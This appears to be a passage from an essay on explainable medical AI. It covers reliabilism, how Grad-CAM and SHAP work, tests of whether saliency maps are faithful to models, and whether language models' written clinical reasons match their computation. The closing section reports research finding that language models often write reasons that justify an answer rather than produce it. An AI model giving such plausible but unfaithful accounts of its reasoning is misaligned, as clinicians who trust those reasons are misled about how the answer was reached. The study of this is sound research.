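Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine depends on it and because reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, software that advised on cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

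A hospital can gather all this evidence without seeing inside the model. Durán and Jongsma also argue that trying to see inside does not solve the problem. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, the radiologist has to know that the map represents the first program correctly. The second program is opaque too, so she would need a third to explain it, and so on. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, see two ways to stop. She could continue until she reached a program simple enough for people to inspect, but the chain would then be too long to be useful, or she would have to accept one of the explanations on faith.

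The clinician can also stop the regress by testing the explanation. If the score drops sharply when the highlighted patch is covered, she has some evidence that the patch mattered, even if the program that drew the heat map is opaque. This weakens the argument against explanations but fits reliabilism well, because she now trusts the heat map because of its own test results. The regress also does not arise for interpretable models, such as those Rudin recommends, since they need no second program to explain them.

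The theory leaves open how reliable a tool has to be. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not", which is far too low a standard for a diagnosis. A tool's reliability also depends on which outputs one counts. In the imaginary study of 1,000 films, the tool was correct on 945, or nearly 95%. It was correct on 99% of the films it cleared but only 67% of those it flagged, and the 67% is what a radiologist relies on when she looks at a flagged film.

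Durán and Pozzi also raise the problem of a system that tells one cancer patient he is healthy but is right about nearly everyone else. Under their theory the system still counts as reliable, and they leave open whether doctors may go on relying on it. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few". Nobody is likely to have every relevant indicator for a system, so the few available can have too much influence on whether it is judged reliable. For example, a tool with an excellent validation study but no record of use could look better than it is.

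They now sort the indicators into three groups: technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice that go into a system, and debate about its results among scientists and others. As an example of debate, they describe BenevolentAI, whose software identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them. None of this required anyone to examine how the software worked. But scientists had time to debate baricitinib, whereas a radiologist has to report a film the same day, so she has to rely on earlier debate about the diagnostic tool in general.

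### How far a tool resembles a drug

Aspirin and acetaminophen show that doctors may use something effective without knowing how it works. They are weaker evidence that a tool that worked in a study will keep working.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism is constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A trial of aspirin is therefore still evidence about tablets sold next year, but a hospital may have replaced the version of the software that was tested. The maker could prevent this by freezing the software, or test each new version.

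Even a frozen algorithm can become less accurate as the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When scans are unclear, it correctly favours a severe form for patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours the severe form. Drugs can also become less effective, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. In the factory case, an explanation might reveal the problem sooner than the track record would, because a doctor who saw the patient's postcode among the reasons and knew that the factory had closed could object at once.

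Some of those patients might have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Their doctors would see them recover and have no reason to suspect a mistake. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, not the indicators Durán and Jongsma list. This is a good objection to the list, but the example is a reason for stricter testing, because a randomised trial is itself a test of performance and a reliabilist can add it to the list.

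A trial also reports an average over its patients. Suppose that the 100 patients with pneumonia in the imaginary study included 20 who had recently had a chest operation, and that the tool did worse on their films:

| Patients with pneumonia | Number | Flagged by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent chest operation | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Recent chest operation | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

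The published figure of 90% would be correct overall but wrong for both groups. Drug trials have the same limitation, and London notes that doctors routinely go beyond the evidence when they adjust a treatment for age or other illnesses. Researchers can report results for each group separately, but only for characteristics they thought to record, and the figures are least certain for the smallest groups.

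The mix of patients can also distort comparisons. Mayo considers the claim that a machine succeeds with 90% of patients and a doctor with 80%, but the doctor may have been given the hardest cases. Randomised trials guard against this by assigning patients by chance, which is one reason Mayo supports them where feasible. She also recalls a Duke University model for choosing breast cancer chemotherapy, which doctors were using before anyone had properly validated it. Its developers had left out data that did not fit. She doubts it was a black box in the AI sense, so a readable design would not necessarily have protected patients.

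Finally, a painkiller acts on the patient's body, whereas a diagnostic tool, as *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out, helps patients only through the people who use it. The equivalent of the trials that established acetaminophen would therefore be a trial in which clinicians used the tool and researchers followed the patients, not a count of correct diagnoses in stored films. London, Ghassemi and colleagues, and Babic and colleagues all ask for roughly this kind of evidence, so the objection applies to much of the validation that developers publish but hardly to what these writers propose.

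### From a reliable output to a decision

Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor with a reliable output must still decide how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms to avoid the side effects of antibiotics. Both groups may be justified in believing the algorithm, but they weigh the risks of sepsis and side effects differently.

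Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and value are not always easy to separate. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may rely on a judgment, hidden from both doctor and patient, about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Even a diagnosis can depend on someone's idea of a normal body. Durán and Jongsma had suggested that software should rank several suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that patients could choose. In their view, the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. But a ranking also depends on a view of what matters, and a patient who cannot see that view may mistake it for medical fact.

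The problem is smaller for a tool that only flags pneumonia. Its main value judgment is where to set the cut-off, since a lower one catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The maker can publish the cut-off and the resulting sensitivity and specificity without revealing anything about the network.

Another objection is that reliability is only part of trust. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. People are disappointed when a car fails to start, but they can feel betrayed when a doctor neglects them, because they expected the doctor to act in their interest. Software has no goodwill, so some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust it in this sense. Holm thinks talk of trust confuses the issue, which is whether the clinician is justified in using the output. That seems right for the radiologist. She needs accuracy from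 the software, and good faith from the company and the hospital, which decide what to test and publish.

A clinician who relies on a tool's tested performance still has to judge whether her patient resembles those in the studies. Holm points out that evidence-based medicine has always required clinicians to interpret evidence and apply it to each patient. He accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a tool because of its record alone, but when she and the patient are choosing a treatment together, he thinks she also needs to know why the tool favours one option.

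In their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They say doctors need not be programmers, but must at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. They also describe their list of indicators as open, and welcome Grote's suggestion to add a measure of the system's uncertainty. Software trained on adults might then report low confidence when given a child's X-ray. This would help the radiologist a great deal if someone had checked that the measure works on unfamiliar films.

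It is harder to see how she should assess whether an output is reasonable. Without reasons to examine, she can compare it with her own reading and the patient's other results. If she rejects every output that disagrees with them, she loses the tool's help when she is mistaken. But if she defers whenever its record is better than hers, she is no longer assessing the output. Knowing the tool's error rates for patients like hers would help her decide when to defer, but the reply gives no rule for doing so.

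Véliz and colleagues also found that Durán and Jongsma say their theory does not require transparency, but one sentence of their original paper calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. The reply describes computational reliabilism as a genuine alternative to transparency and does not mention that sentence. The theory is more coherent if transparency is one of several optional indicators of reliability, useful when a hospital can get it.

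### The double standard

Defenders of black boxes often reply that doctors are black boxes too. London compares a clinician's judgment to a neural network in her head, relying on associations that others cannot inspect. Equally qualified doctors may reach different conclusions from the same facts. Zerilli and colleagues, quoted in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, add that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and invent reasons afterwards. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people worry less about human opacity because they wrongly think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

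This is a strong argument against banning opaque tools. But *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* observes that the argument does not show that an opaque tool is as good as an interpretable one when both are available.

The best answer to the charge relies on the same paper's distinction between explaining a judgment and justifying it. An explanation describes how someone reached a judgment, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it correct. A senior radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia may be wrong about what led her to that opinion, but the reasons she gives can still be good ones. If she points to a hazy patch on the film and a fever on the chart, a colleague can judge whether they support the diagnosis.

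The colleague can also ask the senior radiologist questions. London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who observed that a doctor consulting an expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor. If the radiologist hears that the patient has just had a chest operation, she can think again. Software that reads only the film cannot take the operation into account, and the colleague cannot check anything from the number 0.82 alone. Babic and colleagues propose letting users rerun a model with altered or additional data, which would restore a little of this exchange without any explanation. This would work better for a risk score than for an X-ray, because a doctor can change one laboratory value and see how the score changes.

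A defender of black boxes can answer that the justification need not come from the software, because the radiologist can look again at a flagged film and find her own grounds. If she still can't see the finding, she has little besides the tool's track record to go on.

Many doctors, though, could not produce a comparable record of their own. London argues that software's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than that of an expert's private judgment, and he wants researchers to test people and machines on the same tasks. Under a single standard, the radiologist would need to know how often both she and the software are wrong before deciding whether to change her mind.

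## Heat maps and feature scores, and whether they match the model

A radiologist can't tell what a coloured patch on a scan means unless she knows what the software calculated to produce it. Grad-CAM is a common way to colour an image, and SHAP is a common way to score the entries in a patient's record. Both methods are precisely defined, but their results are easy to misread.

### How Grad-CAM colours an image

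Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with many small filters learned from training data. Each filter in the last scanning layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter found its pattern. One filter might respond to haze and another to the edges of ribs, although nobody specifies these patterns. The rest of the network turns the feature maps into a score for each finding.

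Suppose the finding is pneumonia. The software works out how much the pneumonia score would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. It averages those rates of change over the whole grid, and the average becomes that feature map's weight. Then it multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

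heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the pneumonia score before the network converts it to a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, αₖ is the weight of that feature map, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. ReLU is the step that replaces negatives with zero. An imaginary network with two feature maps and only four cells shows the effect:

| Part of the film | Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | Feature map 2 (weight −0.5) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
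|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the upper left lights up on the finished heat map. The lower left counted against pneumonia, but it looks the same as the lower right, where neither filter found anything. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to another category, such as the dog in a picture where the user asked about the cat. That makes sense for cats and dogs, but a radiologist wondering whether to reject "pneumonia" might particularly want to see what counted against it.

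Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 cells by 14. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, note that a chest film is usually about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels wide. The coloured patch gets its smooth edge from this stretching, and the edge does not trace anything on the film.

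The colour therefore marks places where patterns that raised the pneumonia score were strongly present. It does not outline the pneumonia or show whether the network responded to the haze, a rib or a tube lying across both. Each feature map has one weight for the whole film, so a cell can be coloured even when its pattern mattered somewhere else. A bright patch also does not mean a high probability. If the software rescales every heat map so that its strongest point is fully red, a film that scores 0.10 can look as alarming as one that scores 0.82.

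### How SHAP divides up a risk score

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features in a patient's record as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose a tool estimates the risk of sepsis. With no information about the patient, it gives the average risk, 10%. Given only that she has a fever, it gives 20%, and given only that she has low blood pressure, it gives 30%. Given both facts, it gives 60%. Together, the two facts raise the estimate by 50 points, which SHAP has to divide between them.

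How much fever adds depends on whether the tool already knows about the blood pressure. SHAP therefore tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order in which the tool learns the facts | Added by fever | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then blood pressure | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Blood pressure, then fever | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
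| Average | 20 | 30 |

Fever gets 20 points and low blood pressure 30, which add up to 50. For a model with M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where φᵢ is the number of points for feature i, S is any group of the other features, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output the model would be expected to give if it knew only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group S comes before feature i. In the sepsis example each fraction is one half.

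Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the points meets three conditions. The points must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get none, and a feature's points must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient, breaks at least one of these conditions with its usual settings.

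The guarantee concerns the arithmetic, and the numbers are still easy to misread. Fever alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 20. When the two occur together they add another 20, and SHAP assigns half of that to each. Without the fever, the tool would have given 30%, but a doctor who reads "fever: 20 points" might assume it would have given 40%.

The software also needs a way to leave a feature out, since most models cannot run with blanks. Usually it fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the model's outputs, often assuming that features vary independently. The points therefore depend on which other patients are used. If they came from a ward where nearly everyone had a fever, this patient's fever would earn very few points. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the "average" patient in the data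 may not be a typical clinical case. The software also normally estimates the points, because calculating them exactly takes too long for large models. Even 20 features form more than a million groups.

### Why the points do not show causes

Neither the 20 points nor the 30 points measure what made the patient ill, because fever and low blood pressure are effects of sepsis. Paracetamol might lower both her temperature and the tool's estimate without treating the infection.

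Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that methods such as SHAP produce descriptions of a model and of the data behind it, although people call them explanations. To demonstrate this, they simulated patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew the true causes. They trained a model on 20,000 of them, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. On 100,000 further cases the model was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.80. Then they calculated SHAP values:

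| Feature | True relationship in the simulation | What the SHAP values showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | The strongest predictor |
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | The weakest predictor |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients had lower predicted risk |

Insulin had a high SHAP value because the model's inputs did not include diabetes, which causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the SHAP values would harm herself without helping her kidneys. Smoking had a low value because the model already had the patient's blood pressure. The values wrongly linked younger age to a higher risk of kidney disease because all the patients were in hospital, where younger people are more likely to have been admitted for kidney disease.

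The result for age is a problem for Cinà and colleagues, who hope that clinicians will notice odd reasons and report a faulty model. A doctor who saw that old age had lowered a patient's predicted risk of kidney disease would probably suspect a fault. But the model was correct about hospital patients, and removing the pattern would have made it less accurate for them. The doctor would be right to worry only if a general practice started using the model. Carriero and colleagues, like London, think people can make the same mistake with a model simple enough to read directly.

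Counterfactual images show what would have to be different for a classifier's output to change. A second program alters a chest X-ray as little as it can until the classifier no longer reports pneumonia. If a radiologist compares the two images and sees that a hazy patch has gone, she learns more about what affected the output than she could from a coloured area on a heat map. But the program may alter several things at once, or produce an image unlike any real chest. The altered image also shows only how the classifier behaves. Carriero and colleagues make the same point about patient records. Software can find which entries would have to change to lower an estimated risk, but making those changes in the patient could be useless or harmful.

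### Faithful or only convincing

An explanation that doesn't reveal causes can still be useful if it describes the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness to the model with plausibility to a human reader. Software trained to imitate human explanations may be very convincing, but nothing ensures that its explanations are faithful. The same concern applies to the reasons that language models write. The paper suggests that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. A radiologist would be suspicious of a coloured patch over the patient's shoulder, but not of one over a hazy part of the lung, even if the model hadn't used that area.

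Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that nobody normally has a list of a complex model's true reasons to compare with the explanation. This makes faithfulness difficult to test, so researchers have to test for consequences instead. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, ask whether the regions that an explanation ranks as important affect the model's output "under a specified intervention". The answer can depend heavily on the intervention.

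### Randomising the network

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change when researchers destroy that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as did maps of the plain gradients, which show how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel.

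Guided Backpropagation, which draws crisp, detailed pictures, produced almost the same picture for the randomised network as for the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model. They were convincing because they traced the object in the photograph, which they would have done whatever the network had learned.

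Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some methods still produced maps in which the object was easy to recognise, and an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, ran the shuffled-label test on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Of the methods they compared, Grad-CAM's maps changed most. XRAI's maps, which are built from whole regions, hardly changed, although they should have become meaningless.

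Later work made these results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures, so the test result depends partly on the images. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), a larger study by Arun, Gaw and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation passed on chest films too. They counted a method as passing if randomisation changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's film would. Failing is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and the map could still miss what determined the network's output.

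### Covering the highlighted region

A more direct test is to cover the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and see how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall much faster than when researchers cover parts at random. Researchers can also start with an empty image and restore the highest-ranked parts first, which should make confidence rise quickly if the map is faithful.

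The difficulty is deciding what to put in place of the covered part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heat-map methods on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They covered the scans in four ways and recorded the model's average confidence as more and more of the scan disappeared. A lower figure means that confidence fell faster:

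| What replaced the covered part | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The darkest value in that scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (the network ignored that part) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Covering the areas Grad-CAM highlighted with black squares disrupted the network barely more than covering random areas. The squares were darker than anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. When the researchers instead made the network ignore the covered areas, random covering did much less damage and Grad-CAM's advantage was obvious. Someone who used only black squares could have concluded that the maps were almost worthless.

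The shrinking gap between good maps and random ones is a more important result than the one Poolpol and colleagues stress, that the ranking of methods changed with the type of covering. The two best methods changed places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. The model was also weak, with only 57% of its classifications correct. Poolpol and colleagues reply, correctly, that an explanation should be as faithful to a poor model as to a good one, but they concede that the ranking might differ for a stronger model.

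The comparison also shows that little can be learned from looking at a map. Most of the methods that draw a separate map for each diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores when the network ignored the covered parts ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful by not averaging gradients, scored 0.417, which was worse than Grad-CAM.

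A heat map can look focused and still score poorly on a test of whether it matches the model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* restored parts of chest X-rays in the order that each map suggested and measured how the prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask at 0.683, although its maps looked more focused than those of the methods that did better. The paper concluded that the measure should be used with caution. The focused-looking maps may also have been unfaithful to the model, and this test alone cannot show whether the problem was the maps or the measure.

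Hooker and colleagues avoided the problem of strange-looking images by retraining the network on images with the highlighted parts removed. If those parts mattered, the new network should perform badly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, many popular methods did no better than random in that test. But retraining creates a new network, which may learn to use parts of the image that the original ignored, so the results may not apply to the network a hospital has bought and wants to understand.

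### Training the model again

Researchers can also train the same kind of network twice on the same films, starting from different random weights, and compare the heat maps. Arun and colleagues did this for films with a pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical maps. Among the heat-map methods, XRAI scored highest, at 0.643, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the film, scored lowest, at 0.176. Two U-Nets, which learn from radiologists' outlines to mark the affected area, reached 0.976.

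Maps with low similarity may still be faithful, because two networks with the same accuracy may have learned to use different features, and faithful maps should then differ. *Position* therefore treats stability as a property of a model and a method together. Either way, the result is troubling for the radiologist. If her hospital installed a retrained version of the software, the coloured patch might move even though the diagnosis stayed the same, and she could not tell whether the network was using different features or only the map had changed.

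### Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

The larger study by Arun and colleagues also compared heat maps with outlines drawn by experts. It tested eight methods on two sets of chest films, and all eight failed at least one of its criteria. The results for four of them on the pneumonia films were:

| Method | Beats an average outline | Changes when weights are randomised | Similar after retraining | Similar in a different network |
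|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | No | No | No | No |

The "average outline" was a single map, used for every patient, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation films. It matched the location of the pneumonia better than every method except XRAI. Pneumonia tends to appear in certain parts of the lungs, so a map can overlap with the disease quite well without containing any information about the patient.

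XRAI located the disease best but failed the randomisation test on both sets of films, because its heat maps changed too little when researchers destroyed what the network had learned. A hospital that chose a method only by how well its maps matched a radiologist's outline would have picked XRAI despite this failure.

Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group marked the same films as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heat map methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its strongest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often.

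The overlap varied widely around the averages, depending on the finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% better for consolidation. The model was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but its maps overlapped with them very little. In general, the maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a 14-by-14 grid.

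These figures measure plausibility. To say anything about faithfulness, one would also need to know what the model was relying on, as Saporta and colleagues explain with an argument that can be set out in a table:

| | The map is faithful | The map is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the diseased area | The colour falls on the disease | The colour could fall anywhere |
| The model relies on something else | The colour falls elsewhere | The colour could fall anywhere, including on the disease |

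When a heat map doesn't highlight the disease, the model, the map or both may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which a hospital rejects a good model because of a bad map. Accepting a bad model because of a misleading map seems at least as dangerous. If a model relies on a label in the corner of the film but an unfaithful map highlights the hazy lung, the radiologist will think the model has found the pneumonia.

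Akter and colleagues tested whether maps that fit the outlines better are also more faithful. They trained one network in the ordinary way to classify brain tumours on MRI. They trained another with an additional goal, that its Grad-CAM map should move with the image when the software flips or crops it. The additional training did bring the maps closer to the radiologists' outlines of the tumours:

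| Measure | Ordinary training | Additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the colour inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Confidence as parts are restored (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Confidence as parts are removed (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The three measures of faithfulness, in the last three rows, gave conflicting results, and their differences were small compared with the variation between test runs. The study used one dataset, one type of network and one heat-map method. It does not rule out that better location sometimes brings better faithfulness, but it gives no reason to assume that it does.

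This dataset shows why a heat map that highlights the tumour may not match the model. Earlier researchers had found that software could predict the type of tumour from parts of these images outside the tumour, partly because of how people had selected the slices. Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the strongest point of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. If the networks were using the surrounding anatomy, a map that highlighted the tumour would have been less faithful than one that highlighted areas outside it.

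The result is similar for tissue slides. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) found that Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' annotations, while SHAP did best on tests that removed or restored pixels. He also found that more accurate networks produced maps that matched the annotations better, and took this as indirect evidence that those networks had learned relevant features. But he compared only three networks, and a network can be accurate for the wrong reasons, as the Covid-19 models were.

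### Why two methods disagree about the same output

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 had seen two methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees paid most attention to the top five or ten features, so Krishna and colleagues defined a simple measure:

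feature agreement = (features on both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five features and share three of them, the agreement is 0.6. Other measures depended on whether the features came in the same order and pushed the output in the same direction. Across six methods and four datasets, the explanations often disagreed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising, because the methods calculate different things. The sepsis tool shows how. All the answers below are correct:

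| Question | Fever | Low blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this fact add if the tool knows nothing else? | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| How much would the risk fall if only this fact were absent? | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| How much does this fact add on average over both orders? | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Low blood pressure ranks first each time, but with three or more features even the order can change. Two methods may also differ in the patients they use to fill gaps, or one may explain the raw score while the other explains the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking for such differences before concluding that either method is wrong. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this kind can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, which include points that add up to the output and a form of faithfulness. Better software will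 therefore not remove every disagreement.

People seldom make these checks. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists who used these methods in their jobs. In 86% of responses, the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide. A clinician normally sees only the explanation that the system's maker chose, and cannot tell whether another method would have highlighted a different part of the image.

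### What the methods can still do well

SHAP is most useful when the inputs are already meaningful, such as blood pressure and age. Innani and colleagues consider it fairly mature for named features and regions of tissue, but still experimental for whole images, where scores for single pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible. They advise developers to calculate scores for units that a pathologist recognises, such as cells or glands, and to report which background data they used. A developer who knows the method's limits can use it to find which inputs a risk score uses most, and consider whether any is only a proxy for something else.

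Heat maps can help developers compare models and look for faults across many images. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people could use them to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. However, that experiment used Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. The finding would be more persuasive if someone repeated it with plain Grad-CAM. Unlike a radiologist reporting a film, a developer looking for shortcuts can also follow up a suspicious map by altering the images and testing the model again.

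A heat map may also draw the radiologist's attention to a large, simple finding such as consolidation, particularly when the model is confident, because Saporta and colleagues found that the maps were more accurate then. But if the hospital mainly wants to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend software trained to locate it. On the pneumothorax films, U-Net, one such program, scored 0.404 for matching the outlines, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best heat map scored 0.224. Training such software requires many outlines drawn by experts, which are expensive. However, its markings are predictions that researchers can check against experts' outlines, and nobody has to treat them as an explanation of the model's reasons.

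Disagreement between methods might be useful. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of software that identifies malaria species in blood smears, compared the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The software was right 73.8% of the time when none of the three methods supported its prediction, and 89.5% when all three did. The model's own confidence already provided much of this information, so agreement added only a modest amount, and the results come from a single public dataset. If they hold up elsewhere, a clinician could use the level of agreement as a warning with a known error rate, without having to decide whether any of the three maps is faithful.

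## Written reasons from language models, and whether they match the model

A radiologist has to work out what a heat map means, but she can read the reasons a language model gives. If she describes her patient and asks for a diagnosis, the model may answer, as a colleague might, that pneumonia is likely because of the week of fever, the cough and the hazy patch in the left lung. Grad-CAM and SHAP at least calculate their results from the diagnostic model by a fixed formula, whereas no formula connects these written reasons with the calculation that led to "pneumonia". The model generates its reasons like all its text, by predicting likely words, and it learned from medical writing that is full of good reasons for diagnosing pneumonia.

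### Traces, rationales and cited sources

A reasoning trace is the chain of thought that a model generates before its answer. A rationale is the explanation in the answer, written for the reader. Some tools also cite a source, such as a guideline. A radiologist can open the guideline and check whether it supports the diagnosis, but the citation does not show that the guideline influenced the model.

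The trace is the text most likely to show how the model reached its answer, because the model generates the answer from both the question and the trace. But clinicians often see only the rationale.

Clinicians can grade a model's written reasons for quality. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer scales from 1 to 5 for accuracy, coherence and other qualities. They warn that a high score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process. To test whether the reasons are faithful to that process, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning, much as they cover parts of an image to test a heat map. In their review of the field, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found only one clinical study that had removed evidence in this way. The experiments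 described below add to that study, but all use exam-style questions rather than real patients' records.

### Blanking out the evidence

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

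One question described a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. Together these findings suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, and the model's reasons quoted all of them.

On average, blanking out a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often produced their reasons to justify an answer rather than to reach it. They also write that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their figures show the opposite. ChatGPT began with 92 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The removals spoiled 5% of the correct answers (between four and five) and fixed 31% of the wrong ones (between two and three). ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and Claude's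 fell from 86% to 78%.

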